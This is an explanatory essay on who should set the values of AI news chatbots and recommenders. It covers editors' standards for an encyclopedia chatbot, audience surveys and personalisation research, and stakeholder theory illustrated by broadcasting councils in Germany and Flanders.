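No editor sees a chatbot's answer before the reader does, so editorial standards have to be built into the system beforehand. Enni and colleagues worked on this problem with a Nordic online encyclopedia whose prototype chatbot answered from the encyclopedia's articles.

In late 2025, four senior editors discussed the prototype at a first workshop. They worried that it would draw on outdated or contradictory articles, and that its academic tone didn't suit the young people who make up much of the site's audience. They had a sense of the right tone but couldn't yet turn it into instructions.

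Before the second workshop, in spring 2026, four editors therefore each chose and corrected three answers from a set of 20 that the prototype had given to real users. When one user asked about train departures, the chatbot had described the history and geography of the stations before explaining that an encyclopedia was the wrong place to ask. Another answer, about a form of neurodivergence, contained nothing false, but the editors thought it left out so much context that it could reinforce prejudice. They wanted it to be longer and more complex.

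The group turned these corrections into a list of principles. The researchers then produced four answers in deliberately unsuitable styles, including one with emojis and one that spoke to schoolchildren as a friend. The editors had to use the list to justify every change they made to the answers, or else amend the list. This drew out objections nobody had put into words before. The editors disliked any answer that addressed the reader directly, and one editor said that trying to "crawl into the reader's head" was risky.

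They settled on five values, such as respecting the reader's time and not talking down to anyone, and twelve rules for applying them. An answer should open with a summary, define essential concepts, take its examples only from the encyclopedia, avoid figurative language and make no assumptions about the reader. The project team applied the standard mainly by instructing the model and constraining the format of its output. The chatbot became much less conversational and now gives an impersonal summary, followed by an optional note on how it interpreted the question and a longer section for readers who want the detail.

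Editors can evidently change how a model writes by default, but Enni and colleagues report no test of how reliably the system follows the rules or whether readers learn more from it. The editors could not change the project's earlier decision that the chatbot would answer only from the encyclopedia and turn away other questions. Management owns the project and can override the standard, or quietly neglect it, without the editors' agreement. It also cares at least as much about accessibility as about trustworthiness, and is more willing than the editors to relax the formal style. Enni and colleagues conclude that the editors had influence but not power. They propose making editors co-owners of the project and treating the standard like a constitution that nobody could override without a formal editorial process.

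### Why principles stall

In a large organisation, many more people are involved in turning a principle into software. Cools interviewed 22 BBC staff in late 2023 about transparency and explainability, which were already among the BBC's principles for AI. Editorial teams connected these two principles with journalistic standards, technical teams with understanding their own algorithms, designers with labels that audiences could follow, and lawyers with compliance.

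The interviewees also disagreed about who was in charge. Some named the editorial policy team, others the Responsible AI team or the lawyers, and one had "no idea who's responsible now". Another said that nobody is responsible when everyone is. Some colleagues thought about explaining a system only after building a prototype. In January 2024 the BBC introduced a governance framework, with committees to review particular uses of AI. The interviews took place too early to show whether the framework helped.

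Even with clear roles, someone would still have to decide which value should take priority. Nishal and Diakopoulos reviewed 93 papers on the design of tools for gathering and producing news, and found ten recurring values that often conflict. A reporter who wants to be accurate may keep returning to sources she has already verified, which shuts out new voices. Audiences' desire to know how editors reach their decisions can also conflict with editors' desire to decide for themselves. Journalists can also lose control of a tool they helped design. At *La Nación* in Argentina, they contributed to a system for measuring how audiences responded to their stories. The system was later changed without their involvement, which left them less satisfied with their work and less secure in their jobs.

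Written policies offer limited help. The news and technology research centre CNTI (2026) found that they tend to emphasise principles over practical guidance. They rarely cover how to buy software, even though a vendor's algorithms may subtly influence editorial decisions. The Reuters Institute's *From guidelines to architecture*, published in August 2026, draws on researcher Ramaa Sharma's conversations with 20 media managers. According to a summary of the research in Media Helping Media's *How newsrooms are applying AI rules*, the main safeguards at most newsrooms are still basic guidelines and a "human in the loop", a person who checks the output. Ole Reissmann, director of AI at *Der Spiegel*, told Sharma that the magazine's journalism now goes in pieces to an AI system it doesn't control, which reassembles them under the magazine's name. He replied "We scream" when asked how he thinks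 about this.

A newsroom can prioritise a value because it is easy to measure. Sharma cites a survey of 448 newsrooms by the consultancy FT Strategies and the publishers' association WAN-IFRA. Efficiency was the most common measure of AI's success, with 42 per cent reporting time saved. A newsroom that measures only time saved is prioritising efficiency, even if its guidelines list accuracy first.

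### Which journalists, and who checks them?

Even if a newsroom solved all these problems and could make its software do exactly what its journalists wanted, the journalists might disagree about what they wanted. American and German journalists differ considerably on whether professional standards should always settle what is ethical. The encyclopedia's editors did agree, but only five people, all senior, took part across the two workshops. Junior staff or freelancers might have written different rules.

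An editor can reply that a newsroom only needs a standard of its own, and that it settles disagreements every day because somebody has the final say. This is true, and it makes letting editors and journalists decide workable. But the authority then belongs to whoever runs the newsroom, which somewhat weakens the appeal to the profession's shared wisdom.

Editors may also want things their audience doesn't. Most of the NPO users Harbers and colleagues interviewed had little or no idea what pluriformity was. The encyclopedia's editors were prepared to lose some readers to keep a formal tone, and one said it was fine to make readers "put in some work". Broadcasters have long had this attitude. John Reith, who ran the BBC in its early years, wrote in 1924 that few people knew what they wanted and very few what they needed.

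In the editors' defence, people can value a mix of views without knowing the Dutch policy term for it. The opening summary was also meant partly for readers who struggle with long answers, and talking down to them would violate one of the five values. More generally, experts are useful because they know things that other people don't. That is a good reason to defer to editors on whether a claim is accurate or a source reliable, but a weaker reason to defer to them on how much effort a public encyclopedia may demand of a teenager, or how much foreign news a sports fan should get. Editors know a great deal about the likely effects of each choice, but that doesn't make them experts on what the public is owed.

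The public also has few ways to check on them. Laura Pranteddu, a doctoral researcher at the Università della Svizzera italiana, and two colleagues compared AI guidelines at public broadcasters in Switzerland, Germany, Finland and France. By mid-2024, all the broadcasters had introduced some form of labelling for AI content, and Germany's Bayerischer Rundfunk tested tools in a closed environment before using them. But none of the guidelines included formal audits, an independent review board or a procedure for reporting to the public. *Newsroom AI guidelines lack teeth, study finds* describes an earlier Oxford working paper on dozens of newsrooms in 12 countries. Few of those newsrooms had plans to use audience feedback or enforce their rules.

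Editors can answer that courts, regulators and complaints procedures already hold them to account, and that an outside board with power over the software could threaten their independence. Those checks work best on things people can see. A reader can complain about a false story, but she will probably never know about a story the recommender didn't show her. Newsrooms have little incentive to tell her. Kareem and colleagues found that organisations mostly build dashboards for their own staff, and one interviewee's attitude to explaining recommendations to readers was "don't poke the bear".

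Enni and colleagues suggest a narrower role for editors, who would set the outer limits of responsible publishing while other people help decide what happens within them. This fits the workshops, where the editors were at their best when rejecting something, and the business rules, which are mostly prohibitions. At the encyclopedia, for example, the editors could forbid an answer that leaves out vital context, while others helped decide how formal it should sound to a 15-year-old. No readers took part in either workshop.

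## Should audience preferences decide?

A sports fan is probably a good judge of how much foreign news suits her, because she knows how much time she has, what she already understands and what bores her. Editors may not be experts on how much she should get. In *Four different responses to public skepticism around AI in news*, the media researcher Nielsen (2026) argues that the value of news depends largely on who is judging it. Editors may well misjudge what their audience wants. Nielsen describes research on trust in which journalists talked a lot about transparency, while members of the public rarely mentioned it and cared more about whether they knew the brand, whether the news helped them in everyday life and whether it respected people like them.

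An institution that ignores its audience also risks losing it, and a public broadcaster can't inform people who have stopped using it. According to the Reuters Institute's *Overview and key findings of the 2026 Digital News Report* (2026), which covers 48 markets, 51 per cent of people get news from news organisations' own websites and apps, down 12 percentage points from 2020. Paying closer attention to the audience might not reverse this decline, since people also move to social media for convenience.

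There is also a moral argument that overriding what people want for their own good is paternalistic. Reith's remark that few people know what they want reflects that attitude. The Reuters Institute's *How audiences think about news personalisation in the AI era* (2025) quotes a 56-year-old Argentine man who doesn't like news to be "imposed on or chosen for me". But he was explaining why automated selection makes him uncomfortable, so replacing a newsroom's editors with software that guesses what he likes wouldn't satisfy him.

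### Clicks, wants and judgements

A newsroom that wants to follow its audience's preferences has to decide which ones. People use the word for what readers click on, for what they say they want for themselves, and for what they judge important for society. Take a reader who commutes by bus and has no relatives in care. She might rank three stories like this:

| Story | What she clicks | What she says she wants | What she judges important for society |
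|---|---|---|---|
| A celebrity's divorce | 1st | 2nd | 3rd |
| Changes to bus timetables | 2nd | 1st | 2nd |
| The council's plan to close care homes | 3rd | 3rd | 1st |

A recommender will lead with the divorce if it learns from her clicks, the buses if it follows her requests, and the care homes if it uses her judgement of importance, though she is sincere in all three.

The argument that people know their own interests best supports only the middle column. Clicks can reflect habit or a clever headline, and knowing their own lives well doesn't make people authorities on care homes. If their judgement about society should count, it must be for another reason, such as that they belong to it and have as much right to a say as anyone else.

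Surveys confirm that people use things they don't fully approve of. In the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news and what it means* (2026), only 44 per cent of chatbot users say they trust news from chatbots, compared with 17 per cent of non-users. A company that looked only at usage would count all its users as satisfied.

What people want for themselves sometimes matches what they think is good for society. In the 2026 survey, 45 per cent prefer news that doesn't take sides, and 46 per cent think such news is best for others in society, though these averages could hide individuals who answer the two questions differently. The answers differ more on AI itself. For the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025), the polling company YouGov surveyed about 2,000 people in each of six countries: Argentina, Denmark, France, Japan, the UK and the US. In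 four of the six, more people expected generative AI to make their own lives better than worse. But in three of the six, clearly more people expected it to make society worse than better.

### Measuring what people think matters

The Dutch broadcaster NPO uses a mobile app to ask thousands of people every day about the public value of programmes they have watched, and its recommender uses the result as a weight. NPO also reports every year on a public-value test of its television titles and radio stations, which gives outsiders something to check.

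The daily poll covers only people who chose to watch. They have at least seen the programme they are rating, but their ratings can differ from those of the whole population. Suppose a fifth of the population watches a darts tournament and gives it a public value of 0.8, while everybody else would give it 0.3. The poll result will be 0.8, but the average across the population is 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.3, or 0.40.

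*Civic Ground Truth in News Recommenders*, an Australian plan from September 2025, would ask a nationally representative sample instead. The researchers would collect every article that the commercial site News.com.au publishes in a month, but use only the headline, picture, byline and date, because those are public for any news site. Software would then score how emotional each headline's wording is, how unusual its combination of words is and how much it resembles clickbait, and would use Wikipedia page views to estimate the prominence of the people and places it mentions.

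The researchers use k-means clustering, a standard statistical method, to group articles with similar features, and sample from every group so that no type of article is missed. Each respondent reads a short description of the public interest, then rates a random selection of the sampled articles for personal interest and public interest. Respondents also rate the articles on narrower aspects of public value, which the researchers took partly from Australian law. The researchers train a model on these ratings to predict scores for articles that nobody has rated, using the features of the headlines and the respondents' civic attitudes.

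Asking about personal and public interest separately is better than relying on clicks, since a respondent can say that a story bores her but still matters. The prediction step looks weaker, because "Council to close three care homes" and "Council to close three car parks" would probably get similar scores for prominence, emotion and surprise. Unless the model also takes the subject into account, it may predict similar public value for both headlines, even if every respondent thought the care homes mattered far more.

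The researchers admit that the method isn't wholly bottom-up, because they supply the definition of the public interest. They also expect some people to give the answers they think they ought to give, but suggest this may sometimes help, since they want people to answer as citizens. That seems fair for a question about society, but it makes the result depend heavily on how the definition is worded. The researchers hadn't yet run the survey when they published the plan, and they don't appear to have published any results since.

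### What people want from AI in the news

The six-country survey asked people how comfortable they were with news made in different ways.

| How the news is made | Share who are comfortable |
|---|---|
| Entirely by AI | 12% |
| By AI, with a human in the loop | 21% |
| By a human, with some help from AI | 43% |
| Entirely by a human | 62% |

People's comfort with AI also depends on the task. Fifty-five per cent are comfortable with AI that corrects spelling and grammar and 53 per cent with AI translation, but only 30 per cent with AI that rewrites a story for different audiences and 19 per cent with artificial presenters or authors. They expect AI to make news cheaper to produce and more up to date, but less transparent and less trustworthy. Only a third think journalists always or often check AI output before publishing it.

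These answers partly favour the editors. A newsroom that followed its audience on this point would keep a journalist in charge, although people can be comfortable with a human author and still dislike what she chooses to cover. Nielsen, who worked on the research, also cautions against reading too much into the pessimism, because news organisations publicise their AI failures and say little about the uses that work, while technology companies do the opposite. One such failure was a *Chicago Sun-Times* reading list that included imaginary books. Respondents may therefore be judging AI in news by its failures.

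Opinion on automated selection is more evenly divided. In a 2025 Reuters Institute survey across 27 markets, close to half of respondents were comfortable with it for news, fewer than for weather, music or television. Supporters said it saved time and found stories relevant to their lives, and a few thought it less biased than human editors. Among opponents, an American woman was uncomfortable "because the algorithm is always wrong about me", while others feared it would follow their interests too closely and hide important stories. A 76-year-old British woman wanted a general overview instead.

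Press Gazette (2025) reports that article summaries were the most popular use of AI to tailor the news, with 27 per cent of respondents interested, yet 70 per cent of news leaders in a separate survey were planning to introduce them. People who often avoid the news were considerably less interested in AI tailoring, which is awkward for a public broadcaster that hopes AI will bring them back. However, people who avoid the news because they find it hard to understand were more interested, especially in versions written for different reading levels.

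All these figures have the usual limits of online polling. YouGov's panels tend to over-represent well-educated and politically active people, and the Reuters Institute doesn't treat differences of two points or less as meaningful. A bigger problem for a newsroom choosing its values is that most of the questions are about how much AI people will accept, not what a recommender should aim for. An engineer couldn't use even a perfectly accurate survey of this kind to decide how much weight to put on clicks.

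### Trying to do both

POPROX, an American research project funded by the National Science Foundation, has tried to combine personal preferences with journalistic aims in a working product. It has sent subscribers a daily personalised newsletter of Associated Press (AP) articles since January 2025. *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us* (Higley, Burke and colleagues, 2025) describes what its builders learned.

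Subscribers rate their interest in 14 topics on a five-point scale and can change the ratings at any time. The software estimates how well each article matches the topics a reader likes and subtracts how well it matches those she dislikes. It then merges this list with one based on what she has clicked. Higley and colleagues found no published research on news recommenders that used declared interests in this way, and no straightforward way to weigh the ratings against the clicks. Standard accuracy tests rarely measure whether recommendations match what people asked for. The team still relies largely on "taste-testing", looking at the recommendations and judging whether they seem right.

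POPROX's builders worry that giving readers more control could reduce the amount of informative news they see. For now they leave journalistic decisions mostly to AP, whose editors decide what enters the pool, and personalise everything after that. Many commercial products put a curated "Top News" section above a personalised "For You" section. The builders would like to move beyond POPROX's single list, but AP supplies the top ten stories for each topic and no list of the day's top stories overall, so somebody would have to decide how to choose them.

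Clicks were also a poor guide to satisfaction, because many newsletter readers read only the headlines. The team therefore sends a short weekly survey, but very few subscribers fill it in. Higley and colleagues describe building one small system and don't measure how much personalisation reduces journalistic value. Their experience is still notable because they relied so much on their own judgement, despite setting out to respect readers' stated wishes and having decades of research to draw on.

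### Letting readers set their own feeds

A newsroom may not need to combine readers' preferences if each reader controls her own feed. *Improving social media for democratic discourse* (Cheng, Farzmahdi and colleagues, 2026) proposes several ways to give users this control on social media platforms. In one, a user types instructions in ordinary language, such as a request for more posts about a subject, and a language model adjusts her feed. She can review her past instructions and strengthen, weaken or change them. In another, she chooses among independently audited ranking algorithms and compares the feeds they produce.

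People habitually click on things they don't think are worth their time, and the software then shows them more. The proposals target this problem by letting people say what they want to see. Our bus commuter could ask for fewer stories about divorces and more about timetables. Cheng and colleagues report no tests, but giving people this choice is an attractive answer to the charge of paternalism. A newsroom could offer something similar without first settling on a theory of the public interest.

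Letting readers give instructions doesn't help with those who never do. Cheng and colleagues keep a default recommender in their scheme and warn that few users will switch to an alternative without a clear benefit. The Reuters Institute likewise notes that few people customise their news when they can. Whoever designs the default decides what readers see if they leave the settings alone.

Some news output also has only one version, such as the lead story on an evening bulletin or an alert sent to everybody. If one reader wants sport at the top of a shared front page and another wants local politics, personal settings can't satisfy both. The newsroom could personalise the whole page, but readers like the woman who wanted a general overview would then lose the shared page. The Reuters Institute suggests keeping the biggest stories prominent whatever individuals prefer, but an editor, or somebody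 else, must then pick those stories.

Cheng and colleagues propose a "daily algorithm ballot" for shared settings. Each morning, users answer one question in the app about what to prioritise that day. The platform adds up the votes in each region and shifts everyone's feed slightly for the next 24 hours, for instance by 30 per cent towards local news and 20 per cent away from viral posts. Each person's own interests still affect their feed. To prevent manipulation, the platform could accept votes only from verified accounts.

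A regional newspaper could run such a ballot, and readers might enjoy it, but the paper would still write the question, choose the options and decide how much the vote could change the ranking. People who have stopped reading the paper wouldn't vote. Readers would also be voting on what they want in their feeds, so they might rank a cup final above a council decision about care homes made the same day.

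### Asking people one at a time

Critics can object that most surveys treat people as customers. Asking how comfortable someone is with AI, or whether she would like a summary, is market research. Even when a survey asks about the public interest, respondents answer after seeing a headline for a few seconds and hearing no other views. Someone who rates a story about care-home cuts as unimportant might change her mind after listening to a resident's daughter, or keep her view after a councillor explains what else the council would have to cut. Because a survey doesn't show whether discussion would change a rating, some theorists want citizens to deliberate before they judge.

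Defenders of surveys can reply that far more people take part in them. The six-country survey reached about 12,000 people, many of whom would presumably never give up a weekend to discuss media policy with strangers. A hundred people meeting in person could have a much better discussion of what public value means, but they couldn't rate every programme on Dutch television, and NPO needs new ratings every day.

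## What does stakeholder theory say?

Stakeholder theory begins with everyone an organisation affects, not just its customers. For example, a teacher might be arrested for theft and later acquitted. If readers of the regional paper still click on the story about his arrest, and hardly anybody clicks on the report of his acquittal, the paper's recommender will keep offering the arrest story. The teacher doesn't read the paper, so neither a recommender that follows the audience nor a survey of readers gives him a say in how he is treated. Under stakeholder theory he would count, because the recommender affects him.

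The theory comes from the study of business. In *Strategic Management: A Stakeholder Approach* (1984), the American philosopher R. Edward Freeman defined an organisation's stakeholders as the groups and individuals who can affect, or are affected by, the achievement of its objectives. He wanted managers to deal with employees, suppliers, customers and local communities as well as shareholders.

The two halves of the definition include people for different reasons. A hostile politician can affect a newspaper, so a prudent manager takes him into account whether or not he deserves it. The teacher can do very little to the paper and counts only because it affects him.

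### Three theories under one name

Supporters of the theory have defended it as an accurate account of how organisations work, as good business advice and as a moral principle. *The Stakeholder Theory of the Corporation* (Donaldson and Preston, 1995) showed that these are distinct claims that need different kinds of evidence.

The descriptive version concerns what managers actually do. A researcher could test it at a newspaper by recording whom the editor consults before changing the recommender. The instrumental version concerns results, such as whether papers that treat their sources and staff well later make more money. The normative version holds that stakeholders' interests matter for their own sake, which financial results could not prove or disprove.

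If the teacher is likely to complain, the paper has an instrumental reason to stop promoting the arrest story. If he is too ashamed to contact anyone, only the normative version gives the paper a reason to stop. Donaldson and Preston treat the normative version as the foundation of the other two. They also distinguish having a stake in a company from having influence over it. Job applicants have a stake but no influence, while the news media, in their view, can have influence without a stake.

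Theorists disagree about what supports the normative version. *Normative Stakeholder Theory* (2017) surveys Kantian, contractarian, feminist and pragmatist foundations. A Kantian might object that the newspaper is using the teacher merely as a means to get clicks, and a contractarian might ask which rules for reporting arrests everybody could accept on fair terms. A feminist ethicist might look at how dependent he is on people he has never met, and a pragmatist might try a new rule and see how it works for people. All four would probably help the teacher, but they might disagree about how much weight to give a local car dealer's interest in cheap advertising.

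Barney, Freeman (the theory's founder) and Harrison write in *Stakeholder Theory* that the theory's boundaries "remain contentious" and that no attempt to define them has won universal acceptance.

### Whom do managers notice?

An organisation that affects thousands of people can't attend to all of them at once. *Toward a Theory of Stakeholder Identification and Salience* (Mitchell, Agle and Wood, 1997) proposes that which claims managers notice depends on power, legitimacy and urgency. A group has power if it can get the organisation to do something it would not otherwise do. Its claim is legitimate if it seems proper by society's standards, and urgent if it is important to the group and can't wait. The theory predicts that the more of these attributes managers perceive in a group, the more attention they will pay to it.

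A group can have at least one of the three attributes in seven different combinations, and Mitchell and colleagues named each one. The table applies their scheme to a privately owned regional newspaper that is about to update its recommender. The marks are judgements about how the newspaper's managers would probably see each group, and the marks for another newspaper could differ.

| Group | Power | Legitimacy | Urgency | Name in the scheme |
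|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owners | Yes | Yes | Yes | Definitive |
| Journalists | Yes | Yes | Yes | Definitive |
| Readers | Yes | Yes | No | Dominant |
| Regulators | Yes | Yes | No | Dominant |
| Advertisers | Yes | No | Yes | Dangerous |
| AI vendors | Yes | No | No | Dormant |
| People reported on | No | Yes | Yes | Dependent |
| People never reached | No | Yes | No | Discretionary |

The owners want better results by the end of the year. The journalists have power because the recommender relies on their ratings of public value, though they might lose that power if the newsroom bought its ratings from outside. Readers can cancel their subscriptions, but few know that an update is coming. The regulator currently has no complaint to deal with.

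An advertiser such as a car dealer has a right to the space it has paid for, but not to decide which stories rank highest, which is what it seeks if it asks the paper to demote war reports this month. Mitchell and colleagues' term "dangerous" applies to such an advertiser, though it is a strong word here because they had more violent people in mind. The AI vendor could change the model tomorrow, but has no reason to use that power yet.

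The teacher is among the people reported on. He has two of the three attributes, as the advertisers do, so counting attributes alone would suggest that he will get as much attention. But the advertisers can withdraw their money, while he needs somebody else to take up his case. Mitchell and colleagues call such stakeholders dependent, and give the example of the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill in Alaska, where local residents and wildlife had urgent and legitimate claims but had to rely on others to press them.

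The last row may be the most misleading. A woman who will lose her place in a care home next month has an urgent interest in the newspaper's report on the council's plan, even if she never sees that report. The entry is "No" because she doesn't know what she is missing and so never rings the newsroom. The table records what managers perceive, and they can easily be wrong.

The table describes whom managers notice, which doesn't tell them whom they ought to notice. It therefore shouldn't be read as a list of priorities, even though Mitchell and colleagues' subtitle refers to a principle of "who and what really counts". The teacher and the woman in the care home arguably have the strongest moral claims on the recommender, but they are the only two kinds of stakeholder in the table without any power. An editor could instead use the scheme to find stakeholders like them and give them some power,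 for instance through a complaints form that stops the paper promoting a story while somebody reviews it.

### Seats for social groups in Germany

German law gives some stakeholders direct power over public broadcasters. Each broadcaster has a council whose members come largely from social groups, including churches, trade unions, employers' associations, sports bodies and environmental organisations. At ZDF, one of the two national television broadcasters, the council elects the director general, sets guidelines for programmes and monitors whether ZDF follows them, but it doesn't edit the evening news. Members must act for the general public rather than for the organisation that sent them, so a bishop on the council is not supposed to lobby for more broadcasts of church services.

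Politicians sit on these bodies too, and in 2009 they used their position against ZDF's editor-in-chief, Nikolaus Brender. The administrative council, a smaller body that oversees the budget and approves senior appointments, refused to extend his contract, although the director general wanted to keep him. Roland Koch, the conservative premier of Hesse, led the opposition to him. Two other states, Rhineland-Palatinate and Hamburg, later went to the Federal Constitutional Court to challenge the treaty that governs ZDF.

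In March 2014 the court ruled that parts of the treaty were unconstitutional. About 44 per cent of the members of ZDF's two councils represented the state or were close to it, and the court limited their share to one third. It also barred governments from having a decisive influence on who filled the other seats. Lawmakers had to make room for smaller groups as well as the big associations, and to ensure that the membership kept up with changes in society. One judge, Andreas Paulus, dissented because he thought the ruling left government members with too much influence.

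The states then cut ZDF's main council from 77 members to 60, of whom 20 come from federal, state and local government. New seats went to groups that previously had none. For example, Lower Saxony now sends a member to represent Muslims, and Thuringia sends one to represent lesbian, gay, bisexual and transgender people.

The councils show that stakeholders can have real authority over a broadcaster without running it. The broadcaster also can't choose its own critics, because the law determines which groups have seats. But politicians write that law, and they have to pick from groups that exist and can nominate somebody. This leaves out people who avoid the news and people whom the news has wrongly made notorious, because neither has an association.

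### Seven exercises in Flanders

Most public broadcasters consult stakeholders without giving them seats. *The politics of pleasing* (Donders, Van den Bulck and Raats, 2018) examined how well such consultation worked in Flanders, the Dutch-speaking part of Belgium. The Flemish public broadcaster, VRT, operates under a contract with the government. The European Commission regards consulting stakeholders before renewing such contracts as best practice.

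The study covers seven exercises. Before each of two contracts, academics consulted organisations (84 the first time and 143 the second) and surveyed the public (1,565 people and then 1,710). The other three were a regulator's consultation about a proposed channel for preschool children, a series of parliamentary hearings and a permanent advisory council. Donders and colleagues took five criteria from theories of deliberative democracy:

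- whether an independent body guided the discussion
- whether the participants aimed at consensus
- whether they represented a range of opinions
- whether what they said had a clear connection to the outcome
- whether they had equal influence

They concluded that the Flemish system as a whole failed on all five, although parts of it did better. For instance, the academics worked independently and published their methods.

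The trouble often came after the consultation had finished. Donders and colleagues complain that politicians quoted whichever findings suited them. In the survey before the 2016–2020 contract, the public put entertainment first among VRT's priorities. After pressure from commercial broadcasters, who regard entertainment as their territory, it came fourth, behind information, culture and education. In the same survey, 66 per cent considered a wide remit for VRT more important than any distortion of the market. Policymakers dismissed this as irrelevant, but found it meaningful that 29.3 per cent thought VRT's news sites might distort the online market. Donders and colleagues don't argue that the audience is always right, and plenty of editors would also put entertainment fourth.

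The regulator's consultation on the preschool channel, Ketnet Jr., had a different fault. The regulator asked 45 stakeholders whether they were for or against the channel, but not what changes would make it more acceptable to them. It then judged the channel neutral on three criteria, positive for Flemish identity and negative for its effect on the market. It did not decide how to weigh identity against the market, and told the government that its advice was positive if the government cared more about identity and negative if it cared more about the market.

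Commercial companies benefited most from the system. They could send specialists in media law, while civil society groups had to send generalists. Industry had a majority on the 19-member advisory council. Parliament heard 12 private media stakeholders and nine civil society organisations, some of which were invited only after civil society groups complained about being left out. Taking part could even put a group at a disadvantage, because some participants stopped lobbying the government directly and trusted the consultation to pass on their concerns, while commercial media went on lobbying informally.

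All three researchers had taken part in the exercises, and one had sat on the advisory council for years. They saw things outsiders wouldn't, but they were also judging a process they had helped to run. They tried to limit this problem by each assessing every case. Their evidence on influence comes mainly from comparing what each group wanted with what the government did, which can't prove that lobbying caused the result. A government that already favoured commercial media might have signed much the same contract without hearing from anyone.

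Donders and colleagues suggest requiring politicians to explain how they used stakeholders' input or why they rejected it. A newsroom could adopt the same rule for its recommender with little effort. Donders and colleagues also recommend starting consultations earlier, because the Flemish ones began after public debate had narrowed to a few heated topics.

### Bringing the idea into AI projects

Participation in newsroom AI has so far mostly been by staff. *Responsible Research and Innovation in PSM* (2024) describes Value Cards that researchers made at the BBC for workshops with engineers, data scientists, media practitioners, lawyers, policy specialists and managers. The cards are meant to help these groups discuss and negotiate public service values before making decisions about technology. They might well bring out the kind of disagreement Cools found at the BBC, where editorial, technical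 and legal teams each understood transparency differently. But the researchers described the cards as work in progress and reported no results, so nobody can yet say whether a workshop has changed a system.

Who takes part also affects which values come up. Jones and Jones (2024), in *Public media & AI innovation*, ask which values and voices the BBC's work on AI puts at the centre and which it pushes aside. A group of engineers, lawyers and managers could discuss fairness well without thinking of the acquitted teacher.

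Sorrentino, Barbini and Gatica-Perez (2026) make a more detailed proposal in *Gradual Voluntary Participation*, for which they interviewed ten people at an independent local newsroom in continental Europe. The participants judged AI tools less by how well they worked than by whether staff could influence them and who would be accountable for the results. They wanted a say in what the newsroom allowed and what happened when something went wrong, much more than in technical settings. One journalist asked for guidelines on "what I must not do with AI specifically as a journalist".

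Eight of the ten attached conditions to taking part, mainly about time. One journalist who was willing to help said the extra work should count as working time, and another called everything beyond journalism "an appendage to my actual job". They disagreed most about giving feedback to technology companies, which some were keen to do and others thought should be somebody else's job.

Sorrentino and colleagues turned these findings into a grid. One axis measures how deeply people participate, from helping to define policy, through shaping processes and designing tools together, to building and maintaining shared infrastructure. The other measures how widely they participate, from a single newsroom to groups of newsrooms, the whole industry and the public. A journalist could be deeply involved in writing prompts for her own paper but have no part in setting industry standards. The grid replaces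 the older image of a ladder that everyone is supposed to climb towards more power.

Five principles apply across the grid. The newsroom should recognise people's contributions without forcing anyone to contribute, review its values regularly, offer training linked to actual decisions, let human judgement override the software, and record who decided what. If a values review showed a big enough shift among staff, the newsroom would then review its policy.

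The only evidence comes from interviews at one newsroom, and nobody has yet tried the grid or the principles in practice. Sorrentino and colleagues acknowledge that the framework has no means of enforcement, so a manager could praise everybody's contributions and then ignore them. "Voluntary" participation may also mean little when the boss does the inviting. Readers appear only at the widest level of the grid, where they might comment on articles made with AI, and the researchers interviewed none.

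Some broadcasters may be moving away from direct relationships with the groups they affect. *Governing diversity through AI* (Malik, Khorana and Dreher, 2026), a study of public documents from British and Australian public service media, argues that these broadcasters increasingly treat diversity as a matter of metrics, standards and automated systems rather than of representing people and answering to them. It calls the result procedural trust. In April 2026, Australia's ABC announced plans to end its memberships of the Australian Disability Network, the Diversity Council of Australia and a national Pride in Diversity programme. Malik and colleagues chose not to interview staff or audiences, and public documents show how broadcasters present themselves, not how they treat people day to day. A good metric may also catch a failing that a friendly annual meeting overlooks, but a disability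 organisation, unlike a dashboard, can object that a broadcaster is measuring the wrong thing.

### Who weighs the claims?

Stakeholder theory gives a newsroom more people to consider but no agreed rule for deciding between their interests. The economist Michael Jensen argued in 2001 that managers who must serve several interests, with no single measure of success, end up accountable to no one, because they can justify almost any decision by pointing to one group or another. His argument applies directly to a recommender, which has to combine those interests into a single score to rank stories.

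Freeman argues that good managers look for what people's interests have in common. *Stakeholder Theory and Value Creation* (2011) quotes him as saying that interests sometimes conflict, "but over time they must be shaped in the same direction". His approach works surprisingly well for the teacher. If the newspaper put the acquittal at the top of the arrest story and made the recommender treat the two reports as one item, the teacher would be better off, readers would be better informed and the editors would have a more accurate site. Adjusting the weight on clicks would not have led anyone to this solution.

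Stakeholder theory works less well if a newspaper's biggest advertiser runs care homes and wants a story about neglect to get less attention. The residents need it to get more, and no redesign will satisfy both. The editor has to decide whose claim is better, and knowing that both are stakeholders doesn't help.

*Stakeholder Theory and Organizational Ethics* offers a rule for such cases, a principle of stakeholder fairness inspired by the philosopher John Rawls. People who accept the benefits of a cooperative scheme owe something to the others who contribute to it, in proportion to the benefits they accept. A public broadcaster would therefore have to give some weight to people who pay the licence fee but never watch, whom a recommender trained on clicks would ignore. But the principle would also favour the advertiser, who contributes a great deal to the newspaper, over the residents, who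 contribute nothing. The residents would have to rely on ordinary moral duties, such as the duty not to harm people, which the newspaper owes to everyone, whether or not they are stakeholders.

Other theorists look for fairness in the way stakeholders reach a decision. Buhmann and Fieseler, in *Deep Learning Meets Deep Democracy* (2023), argue that AI companies should join government and civil society in open discussion of what AI is for and how to govern it. They say everyone who may suffer from a system should have equal access to the discussion, get the information needed to understand it, and be free to raise concerns, exchange arguments and change their minds. The care-home company could still take part, but it would have to give reasons that the residents could challenge, and the amount it spends on advertising is not a good reason to bury a story about neglect.

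Buhmann and Fieseler recognise that AI makes their conditions hard to meet. Companies keep some systems secret. Others make sense to experts but not to the public, and publishing more technical detail can confuse people further. Even developers struggle to trace the behaviour of some systems. One recommender could have all three problems if the vendor withheld its training data, readers couldn't follow the ranking formula and the engineers couldn't explain why arrest stories kept coming back. People also need continuing access rather than a single meeting, because the software keeps changing.

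They propose splitting the discussion among several venues, some for experts and some for non-experts, with different duties for the AI industry in each. They argue that experts need this as much as the public does, since engineers often can't see which interests their systems affect until somebody tells them. The proposal is a theoretical model, and they admit that the industry has an ambivalent role as a gatekeeper. In Flanders, too, the groups with the most staff and the best lawyers would presumably have done well in several venues. Paying for the teacher's time and giving him an adviser would help, but someone would first have to notice that he belonged in the discussion. Even then, he would be there because the newspaper had harmed him, whereas some theorists of democracy would give him a say simply as a citizen.

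In *Avoiding our worst nightmares of artificial intelligence* (BI Norwegian Business School, 2021), Buhmann and Fieseler suggest that journalists could help the public follow the debate about AI by translating between technical experts and the people it may affect. That makes sense for software that sets insurance premiums or assesses job applicants. But when the software belongs to a newspaper, its reporters would be explaining their own employer's product, and readers might prefer an independent explanation.

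## What do theories of democracy ask a news system to do?

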